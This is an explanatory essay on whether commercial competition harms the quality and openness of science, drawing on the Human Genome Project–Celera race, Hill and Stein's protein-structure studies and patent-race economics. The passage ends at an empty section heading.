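# Does commercial racing degrade the quality and openness of scientific breakthroughs?

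## The genome race and what the question asks

Scientists compete to be first with a discovery, and in some fields they compete with companies that expect to earn money from it. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about whether this competition brings discoveries sooner and whether it makes them less accurate, less open to other researchers or less safe. The most famous case is the sequencing of the human genome around 2000, when the Human Genome Project (HGP), an international effort funded by governments and a charity, competed with Celera Genomics, a company led by the geneticist Craig Venter. When Venter died in April 2026, New Hampshire Public Radio's obituary, *Craig Venter, pioneering human genome decoder, dies at 79* (2026), still described Celera as the firm that "famously began a scientific race".

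Sequencing a genome means working out the order of the four chemical bases, A, C, G and T, along its DNA. The human genome has about three billion bases.

### From 1990 to 2003

The Human Genome Project (HGP) began in 1990. Congress was told at the outset that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the closing announcement from NHGRI, the US genome research institute. In the early years, the laboratories worked mostly on mapping the chromosomes and improving the technology. By the spring of 1998, they had sequenced only about three percent of the genome.

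That figure comes from a press release of 9 May in which Perkin-Elmer (1998), a maker of laboratory instruments, announced that it would form a company with Venter and substantially complete the sequence within three years. *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998), in the US Department of Energy's newsletter Human Genome News, reported a budget of $300 million. Venter's method, the whole-genome shotgun, broke the entire genome into random fragments, read them, and used computers to put them back in order. The HGP instead mapped large pieces first and then sequenced each one. Venter's colleagues had developed the shotgun on bacteria, whose genomes are far smaller and simpler.

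The HGP's leaders responded by moving their completion date up to 2003 and adding an earlier "draft", as the economist Heidi Williams recounts in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012). A draft sequence has many gaps and pieces in the wrong order, while a finished one meets a set standard, in this case at most one error in 10,000 letters.

Celera started on human DNA in September 1999. On 26 June 2000 President Clinton, with Tony Blair on a satellite link from London, presented both efforts as joint winners, although the work was unfinished. In the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), Francis Collins, who led the HGP, reported overlapping fragments covering 97 percent of the genome, of which the HGP had sequenced 85 percent. Venter reported a first assembly, made from the DNA of five people. Neither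 side had published a paper. The date was partly political. *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, from the educational site yourgenome, describes White House pressure on the HGP's leaders to settle with Celera before a presidential election.

The papers came in February 2001, the HGP's in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*. Celera stopped sequencing there. The HGP went on and declared itself complete on 14 April 2003, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. NHGRI counted about 150,000 gaps in the public draft of 2000 and fewer than 400 in the finished version. Even then "complete" meant as much as the machines of the day could read, a little over 92 percent of the whole genome by the count in yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?*

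### Who paid, and what they hoped to get

Laboratories in six countries took part in the HGP, but two funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the British medical charity the Wellcome Trust, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, *The Bermuda Triangle*, 2018). Their declared aim was a reference work for all of biology. In its reply to Perkin-Elmer's announcement, the NIH (1998) said the sequence had to be at least 99.99 percent accurate, assembled into long pieces, affordable, and available to every researcher within 24 hours. The HGP's laboratories had adopted the 24-hour rule in 1996 as the Bermuda Principles.

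The public project had less lofty aims as well. In *The Common Thread*, John Sulston (2002), the former head of the HGP's main British laboratory, the Sanger Centre, writes as a partisan: one group worked for humankind, the other for personal gain. By his own account, though, he wanted unfinished sequence out quickly partly because publication would prevent it from being patented. He also feared that Celera's friends in Congress would get the public project shut down. The American laboratories, meanwhile, were dividing up a budget: $34.9 million went to one centre, $33.3 million to another and $13.4 million to a third, while five centres from the pilot programme were left out.

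Celera got its money first from Perkin-Elmer, which planned to keep about 80 percent of the company, and then from the stock market. Seachrist reported in BioWorld that one share offering raised $855 million, when the firm had first sought $300 million. Venter (2000) described Celera's business plan to a House subcommittee in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*. Celera would sell subscriptions to a database, much as Bloomberg sells financial data, and five large drug companies had already signed up. It would also seek rights over 100 to 300 medically important genes, and had filed 6,500 provisional patent applications while it chose among them. Venter promised to release the basic sequence for free on completion, both for a scientific reason and because free data would introduce researchers to Celera's software.

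Perkin-Elmer also stood to profit from the race whether or not Celera won, because it supplied both sides. It made the new sequencing machine, which sold for $300,000, and the public laboratories had to buy it to keep up. Sulston quotes the chief executive, Tony White, as saying that the launch of Celera "set off an arms race", and puts the instrument division's sales in the following year at over $1 billion. Sulston had every reason to pick an unflattering quotation, but the company's incentive is clear without it.

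### Quality, openness and safety

Whether racing degrades science depends on what one measures. Quality here means how accurate, complete and thoroughly checked a piece of work is, not how important its question is. Openness is how soon, how fully and on what terms others can see, check and build on the data, methods and code. Safety is protection from harm for research subjects, users and the public.

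These come apart in practice, and the genome race offers an example of each. In January 2000 Celera had a database of human DNA fragments that it described as more than 99 percent accurate, letter by letter. Only subscribers could use it. Anyone could download the public data, but in April 2000 Venter described them to Congress as an unordered collection of over 500,000 fragments, averaging 8,000 letters each. He was a competitor running down a rival's product, and his own fragments had also been unordered three months earlier. Still, the HGP's later count of gaps bears out the general point that its draft was open and rough. (The example also shows that quality has parts. A sequence can have nearly every letter right and the pieces in the wrong order.)

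Safety is a separate issue from quality and openness. The National Institutes of Health warned in 1998 that any technology for reading human DNA quickly increased the need to protect people from abuse of their genetic information. Two years later, Venter raised the same concern at the White House, calling for laws against genetic discrimination and citing a poll in which 46 percent of Americans expected the HGP's impact to be negative. Even a perfect reference genome, free to all, would not have addressed that concern, and better and cheaper reading of DNA arguably makes misuse easier.

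### Credit, ownership and urgency

The word "race" also covers several pressures that can occur separately. In a priority race, scientists compete for credit, most of which goes to the first to publish a result. A scientist whose rival publishes the same result first has been scooped. In a commercial race, at least one side expects revenue, patents or investment from being first or from controlling the result. Urgency can also come from outside the contest, from a government deadline or an emergency such as an epidemic.

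Rivalry existed in genome sequencing before any company arrived. The Sanger Centre and Washington University in St. Louis were the world's two largest sequencers, and Sulston recalls that everyone in each laboratory wanted to stay slightly ahead of the other. Yet the two kept no secrets, shared every improvement in method and released their data on the same terms. Ownership also outlasted the race. Williams notes that between 2001 and 2003, after Celera had stopped sequencing, it still used contracts to control commercial use of the genes that the HGP had not yet sequenced. The HGP also had a deadline unrelated to Celera, because Clinton publicly tied the finished sequence to the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix.

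From 1998 to 2000, all of these acted at once and reinforced one another. Sulston writes that not every leader of the five big public centres cared about beating Celera, but as long as some did, the rest had to keep pace or lose their share of the genome to faster colleagues. So a commercial rival intensified competition among laboratories that did not own the sequence. This makes it risky to infer the effects of either ownership or rivalry from the genome race alone.

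### Why science pays only the first

Scientists cared about being first long before biotechnology. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of this concern in the 1940s and 1950s, and *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) sets out its logic. Merton observed that scientists treat findings as common property, a norm he called "communism". Discoverers give up control of their results and keep only the recognition. Under the priority rule, all of that recognition goes to whoever publishes first, however narrow the margin. Merton quoted the French scientist François Arago, who held that priority could depend on hours or even minutes.

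The priority rule rewards speed and disclosure, because a scientist who comes second or doesn't publish gets nothing. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends the rule as an efficient way to spread researchers across competing lines of work. But Strevens also points out, in a later paper that Heesen discusses, that the incentive to disclose starts only once a discovery is made. Until then, scientists do best to hide their data and half-formed ideas, which might help a rival make the discovery first.

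Heesen thinks this is too gloomy. Most large discoveries break into smaller ones that a scientist can publish along the way. In his model, several scientists work through the same stages in the same order. Whoever completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or hold it back and start the next stage with a lead.

In an example with numbers chosen only for illustration, two equally fast scientists, Ann and Bob, face two equally hard stages, each worth one unit of credit, and Ann finishes the first stage before Bob. If she publishes, she gets one unit and an even chance of a second, so she can expect 1.5. If she holds back, she has an even chance of completing the second stage before Bob completes the first, which would earn her two units. Otherwise Bob catches up and publishes the first stage, leaving her an even chance of one unit. She can therefore expect half of 2 plus half of 0.5,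 or 1.25, which is less than she can expect from publishing. If the second stage is worth nine units instead, she can expect 5.5 from publishing and 7.25 from holding back. In this example, holding back is the better choice once the second stage is worth more than twice the first.

Heesen finds that sharing benefits scientists whenever the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty, and he argues that many research situations are close enough to that. In real cases, sharing sometimes helps the scientists who do it and sometimes hurts them. The physicists Schawlow and Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one, and seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

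A commercial race changes these incentives. Revenue tends to come at the end, from a product or a database, and can depend on competitors not having the data. Companies still benefit from speed, but they benefit less from disclosing their results and may even lose by it. Celera was in both kinds of race at once, which may be why it sold its data to subscribers and also published in *Science*.

### What would have happened with one side only

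The HGP finished two and a half years early, after Celera had entered the race, but that does not show that Celera caused the early finish. Judging the race's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which is unusually hard in this case. According to yourgenome, the Wellcome Trust was already considering a request from the Sanger Centre for money to go faster when news of Celera broke. Within days, the Trust raised the centre's target from one-sixth of the genome to one-third. People who know the history still disagree about how much of that increase would have happened anyway.

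Celera also drew on the public project. Human Genome News reported from the start that the company planned to use the project's DNA libraries. By Venter's own figures, Celera's data covered 81 percent of the genome in January 2000, and 90 percent with the public data added. In 1998, the journalist Paul Smaglik's *Private Genome Sequencing Effort May Hasten Separate Public Venture* had already described the two efforts as separate but "not quite independent".

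The choice of counterfactual also changes the question. Comparing the race with the HGP alone measures the effects of rivalry and ownership together. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require a race between the HGP and a second non-profit laboratory. Williams makes a narrower comparison. She takes Celera's entry as given and estimates that its restrictions reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent, compared with a world in which the same genes had always been public. She states that this does not settle whether Celera's entry was good on balance, because if it led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, the gain from that could outweigh the loss.

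People who have argued over such cases tend to take one of three views. The first is that racing harms science, because scientists in a hurry cut corners and hide their work. The second is that rivalry helps, because a comfortable monopoly, public or private, is slow. The third is that competition itself matters less than the rules on who gets rewarded and what they must disclose.

The question came up again when companies that build AI systems began racing one another to scientific results. Perkin-Elmer sold a machine that only read DNA, whereas an AI company can sell the public the same system it uses to pursue a discovery, so the same people are under pressure both to release the product and to be first in science. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer as a research tool. Whether that was possible is also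 a counterfactual question.

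## The view that racing makes science hasty

Most research improves with more time, which scientists can use to repeat an experiment, check the code or prepare a cleaner sample. But when a scientist has rivals, every extra month raises the risk of being scooped, and people who think racing harms science argue that this makes scientists stop too early. According to Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Charles Darwin made a similar complaint about the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer, which he thought put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In a survey that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very worried about being scooped in their current work.

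In *Toward a new economics of science*, the economists Dasgupta and David (1994) argued that the rewards are lopsided because a team that publishes second cannot prove it would have made the discovery without reading the first team's paper. Journals and colleagues therefore have no safe way to share the credit, even when both teams worked independently and sharing would be better for science. Dasgupta and David warned that competition for these rewards could push scientists into "deviant" behaviour. One of their examples was secrecy in structural biology, where researchers delayed sharing their data. Thirty years later, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the same field to test whether the race for priority also produces worse work.

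The view that racing makes science hasty needed testing because the argument has obvious gaps. Scientists in a hurry might work longer hours instead of doing worse work. A rough first result might be all that anyone needs, or somebody might soon improve it. In most fields, it is also hard to measure how well scientists carried out their research. Citations don't help much because they also reflect the importance of the topic and the fame of the author.

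### Hill and Stein's model

In the model, two scientists independently have the same idea. Both know the project's potential, which is the value it would have if done perfectly, but neither can see whether the other has started or how far she has got. A protein that matters for drug development, for example, has high potential because the paper describing its structure would appear in a leading journal and attract many citations.

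A scientist has to invest to start a project, and the attempt may fail. Investing more improves her chance of starting, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In structural biology, this investment corresponds to the time and money spent trying to grow a usable crystal of the protein.

If she gets in, she decides how long to let the project mature. Quality rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the finished work is worth its potential multiplied by its quality. Whoever publishes first gets a larger share of that value, but the runner-up may still get something, unlike in many economists' models of patent races, where the winner takes everything.

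Hill and Stein solve the model backwards in their online appendix, starting with the decision of when to stop work and publish. A scientist with no rival publishes when the rate at which quality is improving, as a fraction of its current level (Q′/Q), equals her discount rate (r), the rate at which a reward loses value by arriving later. A scientist who may have a rival publishes when Q′/Q equals r plus a term for the risk of losing. This term is larger if a rival is more likely to exist, if first place pays much more than second, or if the two probably started at about the same time. Because improvement slows as a project matures, the added term makes her publish earlier.

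A project's potential does not appear in either condition, so a scientist who was sure of having no rival would spend just as long on an obscure protein as on a famous one. Potential matters at the entry stage, where a bigger prize makes both scientists invest more. Each is then more likely to face a rival, and both respond by stopping sooner. The most important projects are therefore the most rushed, because they attract the most competition.

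The appendix also shows that someone who cared about the knowledge, and not about who produced it, would choose the same stopping point as a scientist with no rival. So in the model, all the time that racing cuts from a project is a loss to society. This conclusion relies on an assumption that helps the case against racing. Scientists can invest more to get into a project, but once they are in, quality depends only on time, so they cannot respond to a rival by working harder.

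### A worked example

A simplified version, which is not Hill and Stein's own, gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose that quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), so that a project reaches 63 percent of its full quality in one year and 86 percent in two. A rival may publish at any moment, at a steady rate of s per year, where s = 0.5 means once every two years on average. The loser gets nothing. The chance of still being first after m years is then e^(−sm), and the scientist's expected reward is proportional to

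e^(−rm) × e^(−sm) × (1 − e^(−m)).

This is largest when e^(−m) = (r + s)/(1 + r + s), which makes the quality of the published work 1/(1 + r + s). With a discount rate of 5 percent, the results are as follows.

| Yearly risk of being scooped (s) | Years before publishing | Quality | Quality, discounted for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

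The values in the last column include the benefit of finishing sooner. Even so, work done under heavy competition is worth about a quarter less, though it appears two years earlier. Mild competition shortens the project by a year but lowers its value by only about 4 percent, because most of the improvement comes early on. (If society were in a great hurry, as in an epidemic, r would be much higher and even a scientist without rivals ought to stop early.) The harm therefore depends a great deal on how big the risk is and whether the loser really gets nothing.

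### The evidence from protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find this shape, structural biologists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern of spots. Extra time can improve both the crystal and the fit. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required authors to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public repository that opened with seven entries in 1971 and held nearly 150,000 by 2018.

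Unlike most fields, this one has quality scores that don't depend on how interesting the result is. Hill and Stein added three of them together to make a single index. The first is resolution, the finest detail visible in the X-ray data. The second measures how well the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside beforehand as a check. The third counts places where the protein's backbone bends at angles that usually indicate a mistake. The Data Bank calculates or validates all three itself, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores.

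Potential was harder to measure. They estimated it by predicting how highly cited each structure's paper would be in its first three years, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the species, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. They counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public. They measured speed as the time from the X-ray session to the deposit, which leaves out growing the crystal, often the slowest step and the one where patience may matter most.

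The final sample had 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind to appear. Among the 16,215 that came from ordinary university and company laboratories, Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential structures were in a race, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Researchers finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months, or 11 percent, faster. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter if the scores follow a bell curve.

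These results fit the model, but important proteins might also be harder to solve. Bigger proteins generally are, and size strongly predicted quality, but adjusting for it shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless people are drawn to famous proteins. The quality gap shrank by about a quarter but remained clear, so evidently the same scientist does worse work on her more important projects. It is less certain that she works faster on them, because the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

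### Scientists with less reason to race

The better test uses a group of scientists who had little to gain from coming first. From the early 2000s, publicly funded structural genomics groups set out to solve a wide variety of protein structures so that others could solve related ones more easily. The National Institutes of Health, partly inspired by the success of the Human Genome Project, paid for this work in the United States. Only 19 percent of the groups' structures in the sample have an accompanying paper, compared with 83 percent of the other structures.

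Hill and Stein found that quality fell much less steeply with potential in the genomics groups than in other laboratories. If important proteins were simply harder, the fall should have been equally steep in both. The two kinds of laboratory did about equally well on low-potential proteins, and the gap appeared towards the top of the range. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on their important proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on theirs. If the genomics groups' decline in quality is treated as the effect of difficulty and subtracted, what remains is a drop of 0.4 standard deviations and a speed-up of over four months, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.

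They regard the 0.4 as conservative, because scientists in the genomics groups did sometimes publish and may have cared a little about priority. But it could be too high, because the groups had larger teams and tended to take on smaller, simpler proteins, and the subtraction works only if hidden difficulty rises with importance at the same rate in both sets. The groups also took about seven months on average from X-rays to deposit, compared with twenty in the other laboratories, mostly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Their structures were if anything better. The measured time is therefore a poor stand-in for care, and the results on quality deserve more weight than the results on speed.

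One of Hill and Stein's results fits poorly with this view. After adjusting for size, they found that structures that had been in a race differed in quality from those that had not by 0.018 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this to recorded races being a noisy measure of what matters, the scientist's fear of a rival. That is plausible, since most losers in this secretive field do not learn of a competitor until near the end, and a scientist may rush because of a rival who never appears.

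To get around the noise, Hill and Stein used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other species, presumably because of their medical uses. An increase in competition of that size was associated with a drop in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate depends on the assumption that a protein being human affects the quality of its structure only through competition. They checked that human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex, but nobody can rule out every other difference. The comparison with the genomics groups is more convincing.

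### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which let them vary the competition at random. They wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists, and 309 completed the survey. Respondents told to imagine a project headed for a top journal estimated a 72 percent chance of having a rival, compared with 57 percent among those told to expect a middling journal. In a second question, respondents told that a rival was very unlikely expected to need 17 months to finish, while those told that a rival was almost certain expected to need 11.

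The effect on care was much smaller. Respondents considered six steps they might take before submitting, including repeating key experiments, reviewing the code and proofreading. When a rival was almost certain, their total score fell by 3.4 percent. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for the steps that bear most on whether a result is right, which are repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Scientists therefore say they would skip very few checks even though they would cut the time by a third. They may be reluctant to admit to cutting corners, even anonymously. Or some of the six months saved may come from working harder or trimming things that add little, which the model does not allow for.

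The questionnaire then went to nearly 100,000 researchers in structural biology and nine other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and 8,237 replied. Competition shortened the expected time in every field. It lowered the score for checks in ten of eleven estimates, nine of them statistically significant. Structural biologists associated a project's importance with having rivals more strongly than researchers in any other field did, so the tendency for the best projects to be the worst executed is probably weaker elsewhere.

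The model ought to apply only if researchers can agree in advance on which problems are important, as they can with a list of unsolved proteins. Coming second must also be clearly worse for them than coming first. Finally, quality must come from steady work, because if it depends on a sudden insight, more time may not improve it.

Other researchers have applied the same reasoning to sample size, which matters in any field that relies on statistics. A larger sample takes longer to collect but gives a more reliable answer. Hill and Stein cite a model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) in which competition leads to smaller samples and less reliable science, and a laboratory experiment by Tiokhin and Derex (2019) that tested the idea.

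### What the haste costs

A drop of 0.4 standard deviations matters only if someone needs the lost detail. A poor structure is often enough to understand roughly what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes a better one. By one published rule of thumb, the resolution has to be 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories in Hill and Stein's sample miss that threshold, and fewer drugs target those structures. This suggests that quality in this range has practical consequences, though it doesn't prove that poor structures hold drugs back, since people presumably work hardest to get good structures of the proteins they want to target.

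However, other scientists later solve the structures of important proteins again, and Hill and Stein found that these later versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap between the original structures and what the genomics groups would have achieved. The main long-run harm is therefore duplicated work.

How much work rushing wastes depends on whether later scientists can build on the result. Hill and Stein contrast two cases. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If he had hurried and covered only half of them, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. By contrast, suppose a crystallographer could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, but publishes after six months at 3.0. The next scientist needs a new crystal, new data and a new model to reach 2.5, which takes a full year.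 Together they spend 18 months on work that the first could have finished in 12.

Hill and Stein estimated the cost of this repeated work by counting the structures that scientists had solved again and multiplying by $120,000, the estimated cost of replicating one. Their strictest definition of a repeat gave 18,963 structures, or $2.3 billion since 1971. The loosest gave 54,816, or $6.6 billion. Allowing for lower and higher costs per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. They compare the middle of the range with the cost of the Human Genome Project.

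The lower figures are easier to defend. Only about 20,000 of the repeats improved on the quality of the original. More seriously, the calculation attributes every repeat it counts to racing, but scientists would have solved some of these proteins again anyway as their equipment and software improved. A second attempt can also cost less than the first because modelling can start from the earlier structure, and Hill and Stein acknowledge that this might make their estimate too high.

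However, the sum leaves out delay. When someone did improve a structure, it took 3.1 years on average, and the best version arrived after 4.1 years. Racing seems to bring the first version forward by a few months. A drug company that needs the good version is worse off with racing if a patient scientist would have produced that version the first time.

### How much the loser loses

In the model, scientists rush because first place is rewarded more than second. *Race to the Bottom* does not measure the difference, but a companion study, Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), does. It found 1,611 races in the Data Bank between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. In each, the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. The losers had done the work and could no longer change much, so what happened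 to their papers shows the effect of coming second.

One race was over the structure of an enzyme complex related to those that clear toxins from the human liver. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did, and its structure became public in June, two months before Leiden's. The Irvine team published in *Science*. The Leiden team published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and noted that the positions of the two proteins were "essentially identical" in both teams' results. Over five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

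Papers that lost the race to publish a structure received 21 percent fewer citations on average, a 56 to 44 split between winner and loser. They were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Most of the loss in citations came from being published in a lesser journal. The loss also grew with the delay, from nothing when the losing structure came out within a month of the winner's to about 50 percent at eight months.

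Even the winner of a race did not always get most of the credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 percent of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got 46 percent, less than the team it had beaten.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much worse than it usually is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and that a competitor then scooped it with a paper in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with recorded outcomes, both for all races and for those most like the imagined one.

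| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Part of the first gap may come from different meanings of "scooped", since a scientist may feel scooped by a paper that overlaps with hers but doesn't describe the same protein. The other two gaps are harder to explain away.

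The formula in the appendix to *Race to the Bottom* shows roughly what such a mistake could do. The numbers are again only illustrative and use the same quality curve and discount rate as before. Suppose that a rival certainly exists and may have started at any time up to two years earlier or later. If the loser gets nothing, the extra term in Hill and Stein's stopping rule is 0.5 and quality is 0.65, as in the bottom row of the earlier example. If the loser gets 79 percent of what the winner gets, as the citation records suggest, the term falls to about 0.06 and quality rises to 0.90. If scientists believe that the loser gets 41 percent, as they told Hill and Stein, quality is 0.79. The best possible quality without a rival is 0.95, so in this example about two-thirds of the drop from 0.95 to 0.79 would come from scientists overestimating what they stand to lose.

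Scientists who fear being scooped are probably less mistaken than this makes them look, because being scooped affects more than citations to a single paper. Hill and Stein also followed the scientists themselves and found that those who were scooped received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work over the next five years. Newcomers to the field received 34 percent fewer. They were also about 6 percent less likely to still be depositing structures five years later. A doctoral student with one project has good reason to fear being scooped more than the average citation loss would suggest.

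Losing early had a different effect. Some teams had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when they learned that they had been beaten. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost late. They tended to add more structures to the paper and to write more about what the protein does and less about its shape. So losing a race sometimes leads to fuller work, once the team no longer has a reason to hurry.

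In the early days of protein crystallography, when a team announced that it had crystals of a protein, other teams by custom left that protein alone, so the first team had no need to rush. Hill and Stein point out that this custom fits their model well. Getting a crystal is largely a matter of luck, so it helps to have several teams trying. After that, quality mostly takes time, and a second team adds little except pressure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists became secretive about what they were working on.

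### Credit and commerce

The structures that show the effect of racing come from both universities and companies. Hill and Stein group the two because, they argue, both face the same pressure to publish first. The second study groups companies with nonprofit research laboratories, which together account for 15 percent of the projects in races and 17 percent of those outside them. Neither study estimates whether company scientists rush more or less than academics.

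The prize in these races was not mainly commercial either. Patents on a protein's three-dimensional shape have always been rare and hard to obtain, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2013 American law has not allowed them for naturally occurring proteins. Long before these studies, Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, had separated scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, from technologists, who work for the private returns on a discovery. The Data Bank records the first kind of activity far better than the second. If a company solves a structure and keeps it for its own drug programme, the structure never enters the data. (The data also stop in 2018, before AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came into wide use.)

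The findings therefore apply to the race between Celera and the Human Genome Project to the extent that both sides wanted credit for publishing first. Celera also had subscribers to satisfy. Paying customers might push a company to hurry, or they might refuse to pay for a carelessly made database, and a study of scientists competing for journal space cannot show which effect they have.

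## The view that rivals make science faster

Outside crystallography, a second team may bring money that the first could not raise, or a method that the first had rejected. It may also give a reason to hurry to a laboratory that had none. People who think rivalry helps science point to all of these benefits, and some add that a result is worth more once two groups have reached it separately.

Venter argued the point about methods before a House subcommittee in June 1998, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998). Three years earlier, his institute had published the first complete genome of a free-living organism, a bacterium, which it had sequenced by the whole-genome shotgun method. He told the subcommittee that a review panel had refused to fund the work because it thought the method impossible. He expected that the reviewers would have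 had "some good chuckles" if he had asked the government for $300 million to try it on human DNA.

Sulston, on the opposing side, tells a similar story. In 1996, the geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Gene Myers proposed using the shotgun method on the human genome. The HGP's scientists had a serious reason for turning the idea down, since about half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, compared with about 2 percent in bacteria, and a fragment from a repeat can seem to fit in many places. But nobody could tell how bad the problem would be without trying the method, which the HGP was unwilling to do. Myers later joined Celera, and the public consortium that sequenced the mouse used the shotgun method for its own draft in 2002.

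Using two methods also protects against the new one failing. Sulston's colleagues beat Venter's institute in a race to sequence the tuberculosis bacterium, partly because the shotgun method did not work on the bacterium's unusually repetitive DNA.

Academic custom can shelter a slow project from competition. Sulston writes that no publicly funded American scientist would have applied to sequence the fruit fly, because everyone knew that Gerald Rubin's group at Berkeley was doing it and the NIH disliked paying for the same thing twice. By 1998, Rubin's group had sequenced 20 million of the fly's 120 million bases. Venter then offered to do the rest as a trial of his method. Rubin agreed, provided that all the data went into GenBank, the public database. The two groups published the sequence together in March 2000. An outsider with money finished the job quickly, but there was hardly any race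 because Rubin was happy to hand over the work.

Even Sulston, who disliked almost everything about Celera, thought that competition and hard targets "push science forward efficiently". He was explaining why his laboratory had needed to stay ahead in sequencing a roundworm. David Galas, who had once run the Department of Energy's part of the HGP, told the House subcommittee that friendly competition between the department and the NIH, neither of which stood to make a profit, had kept the project quick to adopt new technology.

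### The patent-race model

Economists have a standard model of such contests, the patent race, which Glenn Loury set out in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). Several firms want a prize that only the first to succeed will get. Each makes a single investment at the start. A bigger investment buys a higher rate of success, though nobody can predict the date. If a firm invests x to get a rate h, its rivals' rates add up to a, the prize is worth V and the discount rate is r, the firm can expect to gain

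V × h/(a + h + r) − x.

The fraction is the firm's chance of winning, discounted for the wait. A new rival raises a, which lowers every other firm's expected payoff. The public mainly cares how soon any firm succeeds, and the average wait is one divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

Suppose each team costs $50 million, paid at the start, and succeeds at a steady rate of 0.2 per year, or roughly a 20 percent chance each year. One team needs five years on average. With two teams working independently, it takes an average of 2.5 years for one of them to succeed, and with three it takes 1.7.

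| Teams | Average wait (years) | Time saved by the last team added | Cost per year saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 years | $20 million |
| 3 | 1.7 | 10 months | $60 million |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 months | $120 million |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2 months | $300 million |

A race can attract more teams than are worth their cost to the public. Suppose each team costs $50 million and the prize is worth $300 million. Ignoring discounting, six equal teams would each have a one-in-six chance of winning, which just covers their costs. If the public gains $30 million for each year sooner the discovery is made, it would want only two teams, because the third adds a benefit of $25 million at a cost of $50 million. The other four enter because a firm that wins counts the whole prize as its gain, even if a rival would have made the same discovery two months later.

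The duplicated spending this model predicts depends on the numbers used. If each year were worth $500 million, as it might be in an epidemic, the public would want seven teams, but the prize would attract only six.

The waste also depends on when teams spend the money. If they pay as they go and all stop when one succeeds, two teams spend twice as much per year but for half as long on average, so the average total cost is the same as for one team. Timing also affects how firms respond to rivals. In Loury's model, a firm invests less when it has more rivals because it is less likely to win. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed the model so that firms paid running costs until one of them won, and found that each firm then spends more when it has more rivals.

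The example also assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same method and it cannot work, adding teams does not help. If two unrelated methods each have an even chance of being workable, trying both instead of one cuts the risk of having no workable method from one in two to one in four.

Sequencing the human genome was only partly a lottery of this kind. The HGP's method was slow but known to work, and the completion date depended mostly on machines, staff and money. Celera could therefore speed up the public project mainly by changing how much the project's funders spent and what they asked for first.

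### Whether Celera hurried the public project

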